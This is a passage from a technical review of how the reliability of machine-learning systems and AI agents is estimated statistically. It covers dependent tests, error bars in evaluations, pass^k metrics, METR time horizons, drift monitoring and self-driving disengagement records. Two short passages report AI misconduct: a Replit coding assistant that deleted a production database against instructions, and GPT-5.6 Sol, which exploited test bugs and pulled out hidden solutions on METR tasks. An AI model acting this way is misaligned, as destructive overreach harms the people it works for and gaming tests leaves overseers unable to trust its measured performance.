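Evidence about a neural network itself can contribute to the prior. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the cell-based method for this purpose. The extended method starts with a safety target for a whole vehicle and uses fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into accidents, to work out what the target requires of the vehicle's image classifier. It then estimates how often the classifier will fail in use. Any weakness in the estimate, such as optimistic labels for empty cells, carries over into the prior.

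Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence that a system may have no faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. If an assessor is 70% confident that a simple reactor shutdown system is free of faults, the same formula with ε set to zero requires about 21,000 failure-free tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with 29,956 from the zero-failure bound. An assessor could not reasonably have that confidence in a neural network that drives a car, but might have it in the car's emergency stop.

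Developers can also release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. An operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation raises a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited future period. The early vehicles still expose people to a risk that nobody has fully measured, but their small number limits that exposure.

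### Dependence between tests

The calculations so far treat every test as separate evidence, but tests often succeed or fail for a shared reason. If a chatbot misunderstands a customer's first message, its next nine replies may be wrong because of that misunderstanding.

For groups of equal size, a standard correction is

Effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where N is the number of responses, m is the number in each group and r is the correlation between responses in the same group. With 2,000 responses from 200 conversations of ten turns each and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample is 2,000 / 3.7, or about 540. If 2% of the responses are failures, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. Someone who treated the responses as independent would report 1.4% to 2.6%.

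The correlation can be large in real benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that account for groups of related questions with ones that ignore them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H. Repeated attempts at the same question are also dependent, so counting each attempt as a separate question overstates the precision in the same way.

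An assessor can estimate the correlation from failures, but not when every test passes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore includes doubt about independence in the prior. Its model has two unknowns: the probability of failure on demand and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals the failure probability, tests are independent. If it is higher, failures come in runs, and so do successes. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so a system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests.

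Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who began 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a nuclear protection system would fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Each also thought there was a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated and a 5% chance that they were negatively correlated. At first, their confidence grew almost as fast as it would have if they had assumed the results were independent. After enough failure-free tests, it peaked and then fell towards zero.

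The fall comes from comparing two explanations for a long run of successes. If the tests are independent, a system with even a very small failure probability should eventually fail. As the run grows, it becomes more plausible that the tests are all easy in the same way, or that the oracle cannot detect failures. The coffee-ordering agent's automatic gate passed every conversation, so it would have produced a perfect record however many tests were run.

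In these results, assuming independence did little harm in several cases. Doubts about negative correlation had no visible effect. Doubts about positive correlation mattered little in short tests, and an assessor with strong prior confidence could run more tests before the answers with and without the independence assumption diverged.

The possibility of a fault-free system also prevents the fall. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show that confidence then rises towards a ceiling:

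Ceiling = θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

where θ is the prior confidence that the system has no faults, b is the claimed limit and φ is the prior probability of positive correlation. With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the ceiling is about 93%, so no amount of failure-free testing will give 95% confidence. The assessor would have to reduce φ below about 3.7% by other means, for example by planting known failures to check that the oracle catches them.

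A few isolated failures can help for a similar reason. In Salako and Zhao's example of a self-driving car, such failures were evidence that the outcomes were not all copies of one another, and confidence could eventually approach certainty. Consecutive failures required more miles than the same number of isolated ones. These results come from a model in which each outcome depends directly only on the one before, so they do not cover patterns such as failures that return every winter.

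### Uncertainty in published evaluations

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review does not cover the system cards and technical reports that companies publish with their models. Miller notes that Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 was unusual in giving confidence intervals, but that those for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored the grouping of questions.

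Smaller reviews found that some papers omit information needed to judge how reliable their results are. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that 12 of 27 papers evaluating one class of model gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found no measure of variability for 21 of 28 results reported in studies of fairness in AI hiring tools. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tried to check 16 claims about models that developers had shrunk to save memory or computation, but for four of the claims, the original papers left out something the calculation needed, such as the sample size.

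Some recent benchmarks do report confidence intervals. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for medical speech analysis, gives them in all its results tables. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) calculated them for a test of 41 items, found that almost none of the differences between AI companies could be distinguished from noise, and published no ranking. Its intervals cover only the choice of items, not errors in grading.

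Miller's basic recommendation is to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score:

Standard error = √[s(1 − s) / n]

where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of independent questions. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, has 164 problems, so a model that scores 84% has an interval of about 78% to 90%.

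When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question. The same questions are usually hard for both models, and this comparison removes that shared variation. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, but the only statistically clear difference is its loss on the third. Miller also recommends calculating beforehand whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

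The usual formula fails for the most reliable systems. When a system gets a perfect score, s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval has zero width whether the test had 100 questions or 10,000. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because resampling a list of successes never produces a failure. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that its own bootstrap intervals may be too narrow for rates below about 10%. The zero-failure bound avoids this problem, as does an exact binomial interval when there are a few failures.

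A lack of convenient tools may explain some of the poor reporting. *evalci* (2026) introduces software that uses decades-old statistical methods to calculate grouped and paired intervals from evaluation results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template that covers how an evaluation accounts for uncertainty when comparing models.

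## Repeated runs and multi-step tasks in language models and agents

An agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task, such as looking up a booking and then issuing a refund. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can complete a task on one run and fail on the next. Switching off the random choice does not fully solve this, because rounding differences that depend on server load can still change the output. An average score based on one run per task, even with a correct confidence interval, therefore cannot show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or how likely it is to succeed many times in a row.

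### Success on every try and on at least one

Suppose two agents each handle ten equally common kinds of request, and both succeed 90% of the time on average. Agent A always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, while Agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. A tester picks a kind at random and gives each agent eight independent tries at it.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
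| Success on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all eight tries | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% |
| Success on at least one try | 90% | over 99.99% |

Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all k tries pass^k and the chance of succeeding on at least one pass@k. A high pass@k is valuable when someone can easily recognise a good result, for example by running a program's tests. Agent B can then try again after a failure, but retrying never helps Agent A with the tenth kind of request. Pass^k is more relevant when every try affects a different customer. Agent A's operator can also send the tenth kind of request to a person, whereas Agent B's operator has no such rule to follow.

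*CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, estimates pass^k from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. The standard formula for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester averages the result over all tasks. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, its estimated pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

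*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k tries at a task succeed, with a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all of eight tries. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-try success rate. This ratio is the chance that two more tries succeed once the first has. It is 1 for Agent A and 0.81 for Agent B. An agent that always completes the same tenth of the tasks and never completes the others also scores 1, so the ratio is informative only alongside the single-try rate.

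### Errors over many steps

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, an agent completes 100 steps only 37% of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need about 99.99% success per step.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it notices and repairs nine tenths of its mistakes before they do damage, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and the chance of completing the task rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. Repairs can also introduce errors. If the agent also ruins the task by wrongly changing one good step in 500, the chance falls to 74%.

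Some mistakes cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions not to. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and a fifth of its mistakes are irreversible, it will complete at most 82% of 100-step tasks, even if it repairs every other mistake. An assessor therefore needs to know how often an agent makes mistakes, how often it recovers from them, and which actions it cannot reverse.

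### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit research institute, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds half of the time. The strongest models they tested had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

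METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure for estimating time horizons. Human experts attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human completion time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human completion times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

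METR last updated its results in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
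| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The success rate a user requires can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap.

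The 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons. If every step failed independently at a constant rate, the ratio would be about three. For example, an agent with 99% success per step has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. The larger ratios suggest that tasks of similar length differ widely in difficulty. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it behaved partly like Agent A and partly like Agent B.

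METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to what an unattended system needs. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Measurements on the longest tasks are also unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the runs with these exploits as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

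Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work show much shorter time horizons on real research tasks than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes. Their success rate without help on those tasks was therefore less than half the overall rate.

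### Four dimensions of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, proposes twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and resource use across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
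| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, through calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The study also reworded each task in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

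They found only small improvements in overall reliability over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks that they had completed in another run. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Most coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but many still struggled when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some recent models.

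New agents may still fail less often than old ones despite these results, because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and the researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy. If an agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while those three scores stay the same, its failure rate falls from 40% to 10% but its overall score does not change. The researchers present their metrics as a working set of measurements. They argue that a probability of failure would require an agreed definition of failure, a fixed range of demands and stated operating conditions, which agents do not yet have.

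Some of the pattern may also come from how they measure consistency. For each task, the score for outcomes is

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90% would score 0.64, then 0, then 0.64 again, if the tester knew the rates exactly. With only five runs the score also tends to be too high, averaging 0.2 instead of 0 for an agent that succeeds half of the time.

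This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have several ways to solve a task and vary between them. But a small model that fails on every run of a hard task also receives the maximum consistency score for that task.

Robustness has a similar limitation, because it is a ratio. An agent whose accuracy drops from 40% to 38% when a tester rewords the instructions scores 0.95. One that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.90 but completes more than twice as many of the reworded tasks.

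The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but they argue that greater capability doesn't yet guarantee reliability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two such agents with the same accuracy can still differ as much as Agents A and B do. The researchers also acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable, since someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time.

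### Failures that depend on earlier turns

Repeated runs each start afresh, but in a long conversation, earlier turns can make later failures more likely. HIP-LLM treats outcomes as independent. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends it with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a conversation is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, each with its own success rate. After every task, the conversation either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

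The chance of n successes in a row, starting from state s, is

R(s, 1) = θ(s)

R(s, n) = θ(s) × Σ A(s, s′) · R(s′, n − 1)

where θ(s) is the success rate in state s, A(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′, including s itself.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of reading questions in one continuous conversation and programming problems in another. They fitted a three-state model to Claude's results on the reading questions. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to their published values.

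| State | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average stay | Chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 97.8% | 45 tasks | 24% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 93.9% | 16 tasks | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 95.2% | 21 tasks | 1.6% |

If these states are real, a user whose conversation has entered state 2 should start a new conversation, since the trouble will probably last for many more tasks. The user could not learn this from an average success rate.

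In simulated data with strong dependence, the hidden Markov model predicted later outcomes much better than HIP-LLM and estimated the success rate more accurately. But the evidence from the real conversations is weak. On the held-out final 30% of Claude's reading session, the three-state model gave the observed results only about 1.2 times the probability that a one-state model did. For Claude's programming problems and GPT-5.2's reading questions, a one-state model predicted best, so there was no sign of dependence.

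The researchers found that their model gave a wider uncertainty interval than HIP-LLM for Claude's reading questions, and took this as a sign that assuming independence leads to overconfidence. But when they shuffled the outcomes completely, which should remove any effect of order, the interval grew from 21.8 to 22.8 percentage points. In simulated data without any dependence, the three-state model's interval was still more than five times as wide as HIP-LLM's. Much of the extra width may therefore come from fitting a more complicated model.

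Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept rather than direct evidence about real conversations, in which people change the subject and react to mistakes. Asking the same questions in new and ongoing conversations would test more directly whether the conversation history causes failures.

### Frequencies of use, side effects and severity

None of these metrics weights tasks by how often they occur in real use. If the kind of request Agent A cannot handle made up 1% of a company's requests, its failure rate there would be 1%. At a company where that kind made up 40%, the rate would be 40%. Agent B's failure rate would be 10% at both. Repeated runs of the same task also do not count as separate tasks. If an agent passes all 130 runs of the 26 airline tasks, and those tasks are a random sample of real requests, the 95% upper bound on the share of requests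 it cannot handle dependably is about 11%. With 130 independent tests, the bound would be 2%.

The assessor also has to decide where a task begins and ends. Zhao points out that resolving one billing dispute may take several turns, and that anyone claiming an agent is reliable must state how they count conversations that the customer abandons or the agent passes to a person. Otherwise, an agent that hands over every difficult case could appear very reliable.

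Checking only the final result can miss harm along the way. τ-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. An agent that changes the right booking without first verifying the caller's identity passes this check, although an impostor could exploit the same shortcut. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake and that none involve other autonomous agents. On most of them, an agent can break something and start again, which may be impossible in a company's live systems.

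The Princeton safety metrics address part of this problem by having a language model examine the whole record of a run for broken rules. It rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the safety score is

Safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.98, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 2%. The overall score excludes safety so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. The safety score can still hide them, however, so each level of severity needs its own limit.

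## Failure records, drift and new versions

Suppose an inspector finds in January that the bracket network fails on 0.7% of demands. By June, the lamp above the belt has dimmed, the factory has a new steel supplier and engineers have retrained the network twice. The January test may have been sound, but it is weak evidence about June. Most evaluations are snapshots like this one, whereas reliability concerns a period of use. To cover that period, an assessor needs dated failure records and a way to notice changed conditions. When engineers change the network, the assessor also has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

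### The SMART framework

Hong and colleagues organise the assessment of a system over time into five components, whose initials spell SMART.

| Component | What the assessor does | In the bracket factory |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the system | Divides it into hardware and software, and traces how they affect each other and depend on their surroundings | Camera, lamp, network and gate |
| Metrics of reliability | Chooses the event that counts as a failure and the unit of use | Misdirected brackets per thousand photographed |
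| Analysis of failure causes | Looks for causes in the operating environment, the data and the model | A dim lamp, mislabelled training photographs, a network that overlooks fine cracks |
| Reliability assessment | Fits a statistical model to dated failures and uses it to forecast | The number of failures to expect next month |
| Test planning | Chooses tests that yield useful failure data efficiently | Extra photographs of oily brackets |

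For the assessment step, they propose counting events that could disturb the system and multiplying by the chance that each leads to a failure:

Failure rate = Σ (arrival rate of event type j × probability that such an event causes a failure)

Suppose an oil leak occurs twice a week and causes a failure half the time, while the lamp flickers 50 times a week and causes a failure 2% of the time. Each source then adds one failure a week. The arrival rates depend mainly on the plant and the failure probabilities mainly on the network, so recording them separately helps show whether the plant or the network needs fixing.

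*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) summarises three ways to make failures appear sooner in a test. The tester can run more demands, feed in corrupted or unbalanced data, or impose difficult conditions such as bad weather. As with any test designed to find faults, the resulting failure rate does not apply to ordinary use without a correction.

Records of failures also need a count of uses. Hong and colleagues found that 72 of the 126 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, which is based mainly on news stories, could relate to reliability. Deaths or injuries occurred in 29 of the 72. Nobody can calculate failure rates from these numbers, because the stories don't include how often people used the systems without trouble.

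### Failure rates that change over time

The usual model for repeated failures is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the failure rate can change over time. An assessor can fit one to the failures of a fleet of test cars.

1. Record the date of every failure and the distance each car drove.
2. Write the failure rate of car i on day t as λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t). Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's failure rate per thousand miles.
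3. Add up a car's rate over a period to get its expected number of failures, Λ. The model treats separate periods as independent, and the chance of exactly d failures is Λᵈe^(−Λ)/d!. A car that drives 5,000 miles at a rate of 0.1 failures per thousand miles has an expected 0.5 failures and a 61% chance of none.
4. Choose a family of curves for λ₀(t).
5. Find the settings that make the recorded failures most probable. For each car, this means multiplying together its rates at the times of its failures, then multiplying by e^(−Λ) for the whole period. The first part rewards a curve that is high when failures occurred, and the second penalises one that predicts too many.
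6. Compare families with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of settings minus twice the logarithm of the probability from step 5. Lower is better, so an extra setting has to improve the fit enough to justify itself.

Three families of formulas are common in software engineering. Each gives the expected total number of failures by day t for a car that drives a thousand miles a day, but the meaning of the parameters θ differs from family to family.

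| Curve | Expected failures by day t | Behaviour of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | (1/θ₁) · ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t) | Starts at θ₂ and falls more and more slowly |
| Gompertz | θ₁ · θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₁θ₃ | May rise at first, then falls |
| Weibull | θ₁ · [1 − e^(−θ₂t^θ₃)] | Falls from the start or after an early rise, as the total approaches θ₁ |

In all three, the failure rate eventually approaches zero. That suits a program whose programmers remove faults as they find them. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not suit AI systems, which depend more on their surroundings and may contain errors that nobody can remove. They describe a 1990 proposal to add a constant failure rate to a falling one, so that the total levels off above zero. If conditions are worsening, the assessor needs a curve that can keep rising, such as the power law λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1) with β above 1.

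### Test records from four self-driving car companies

California has required companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode because its technology fails or because the driver needs to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted the three curves to reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

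| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per thousand miles | Best of the three curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa-Okumoto |

They concluded that reliability was improving overall. By their estimates, the disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise, and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. Zoox showed no improvement. Its best Musa-Okumoto curve was a flat line at 0.593, which is its disengagements divided by its mileage.

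The evidence for improvement is strongest for Cruise. Pony AI's hundredfold fall depends on its first 200 days, when all its disengagements came from two cars driving only about ten miles a day. With the published settings, Waymo's curve rises from 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months before falling to 0.056.

The choice of curve is also uncertain. For Waymo, the AIC values of the Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto curves differ by only 0.08. A more flexible curve made of smooth segments fit better than the best of the three, by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI. A forecast beyond the two years would therefore depend heavily on which curve the assessor chose.

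Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same records as monthly totals. They estimated that the rate fell by 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, and was roughly flat at Zoox. Waymo's estimated fall was 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected from a Poisson process. When adjusted for this extra variation, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%, so the data do not establish that Waymo's rate fell.

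Hong, Min and colleagues had looked for a different kind of extra variation and found no sign that some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others. Both results can be right, because bad weather or a change of route could affect a whole fleet in the same month without making any one car worse than the rest.

### Whether a takeover is a failure

Counting disengagements as failures relies on the test driver to judge when the car has failed. A driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation safely, or may miss a dangerous mistake. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its driver catches 90% of these mistakes but also takes over needlessly four times every 10,000 miles. The recorded rate is 4.9 disengagements per 10,000 miles. If drivers come to trust the car and halve their needless takeovers, the rate falls by 41% to 2.9, even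 though the car has not changed.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Zoox's rate was seven times Waymo's, but Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where driving is difficult. The reports do not include the car's speed or the type of road, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the streets.

Disengagements may still be useful for planning tests. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses their rate as a stand-in for reliability to plan vehicle tests, but such a plan can only support claims about disengagements. Pan and colleagues advise against combining disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe, unless the model accounts for severity.

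More recent disengagement counts would not settle the question, because they omit much of the driving that matters. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does not require disengagement reports from vehicles operating under deployment permits, as opposed to testing permits. It has also moved away from the measure. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to report system failures that affect driving instead of disengagements, to avoid over-reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

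Companies must now also report immobilised vehicles, hard braking, more details of collisions and the miles their vehicles travel, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Assessors will be able to use the mileage to calculate the rates of these events. They will still need to interpret hard braking, since it is sometimes the correct response to a pedestrian stepping into the road.

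### The planned ISO/IEC specification

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 25570, that takes the same statistical approach. ISO/IEC's outline, *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (August 2024), lists Poisson processes and the three curves among its models and uses the four-company vehicle study as an example. The German standards body DIN, on its page *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, gives 12 February 2025 as the project's start date and in May 2026 still listed it as a working draft, an early stage. The latest target date in the formal ISO/IEC proposal is 15 May 2027.

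According to the outline, reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is "factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust". Taken literally, this would make the specification of little use for classifiers, because a network could run for years without crashing while labelling every bracket "good", including the cracked ones.

The outline's own examples suggest a broader meaning. In one, an AI agent that proposes overlapping meetings has a reliability failure even though its software keeps running. The exclusion makes more sense as a division of labour, in which someone else decides which outputs were failures and the statistician estimates how often they will recur. The statistician can then use the same Poisson model for crashes, wrong answers or unfair decisions.

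But the estimate can be no better than the failure record, as the coffee-ordering agent's faulty gate shows. The specification will therefore need to make assessors state what they counted as a failure and how they checked for it. Leaving out robustness is harder to justify, because dim lamps and misspelled requests are part of ordinary use. The proposal refers to separate ISO/IEC projects for robustness, although the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists it as part of reliability.

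### Drift detection and false alarms

Drift is distribution shift that develops during use. A monitor can compare recent inputs with earlier ones without needing labels. It would probably detect painted brackets, but it might also flag a harmless change in the colour of the conveyor belt. In Lee's supply-chain study, standard tests also flagged a shift that did almost no harm.

Input monitors can also miss changes in which labels are correct. If a customer starts rejecting small dents, the photographs look the same as before, but some now need a different label. Pan and colleagues suggest also tracking outputs, such as how often the system abstains or people override it, and rerunning a fixed set of known cases. These cases can expose a faulty software change, but someone has to update their labels when the customer's standards change.

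Any monitor has to balance false alarms against delay. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff may learn to ignore them. Suppose the factory's inspector rechecks 200 random brackets a day, and painted brackets raise the failure rate from its normal 0.7% to 1.7%. If the brackets are independent and the inspector makes no mistakes, the results depend on the alarm threshold as follows.

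| Failures in one day that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10 weeks | 4 days |
| 7 or more | almost 5 years | 18 days |

The factory may prefer the higher threshold if each misdirected bracket costs little, but it should accept more false alarms if a cracked one could injure somebody. A sequential test, which accumulates evidence from day to day, can detect a small, lasting rise sooner than separate daily counts.

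Brackets from the same batch of steel resemble each other, so real brackets are not independent. A single bad batch can therefore trigger an alarm whose calculated probability is very low. Pan and colleagues warn that such dependence undermines standard tests on data streams. One approach they describe is to calibrate a drift score first and then apply the sequential test to that score. The factory could set its threshold using several months of its own records, keeping whole batches together.

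### When old evidence counts for a new version

After an update, the recorded failures belong to a system no longer in use. Pan and colleagues recommend logging every change to a model, prompt or tool, retesting the parts it affects, and comparing failure rates before and after. Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, though, if the new version is probably at least as good.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much the old evidence can support. They assume that the new version has the same job and the same operating environment as the old one. The assessor states two partial beliefs:

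P(new PFD ≤ old PFD) = c

P(old PFD ≤ p) = 1 − α

As in the conservative method for self-driving cars, they then look for the prior distribution that fits these beliefs and gives the worst result. Before any tests of the new version, and provided c is greater than α, the worst expected probability of failure on demand is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, and 99% confident that the old one fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the 10% and 1% doubts do not overlap, so there is an 11% chance that at least one belief is wrong. If one is wrong, the new version might fail on every demand, so its worst-case expected failure probability is 11.1%.

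A few successful tests make such a terrible version very unlikely. The table compares the worst case with the failure probability expected by an observer who ignores the old version and initially considers all failure probabilities equally likely. After n tests without failure, this expected probability is 1/(n + 2).

| Failure-free tests of the new version | Worst case using the old evidence | Observer with no prior opinion |
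|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old evidence is most useful when the new version has had little testing. It helps only to a limited extent because it supports a claimed failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 for the old version, and the new one may be no better. The observer's lower figure after 10,000 tests assumes that all failure rates were equally likely before testing, so it is not a worst case.

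To get below 0.1% with this method, the assessor needs stronger beliefs about the old version. If the assessor believes there is an even chance that it has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests bring the worst case down to 0.0037%. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown device, but hardly for a large neural network.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Doing so seems cautious but can be far too optimistic.

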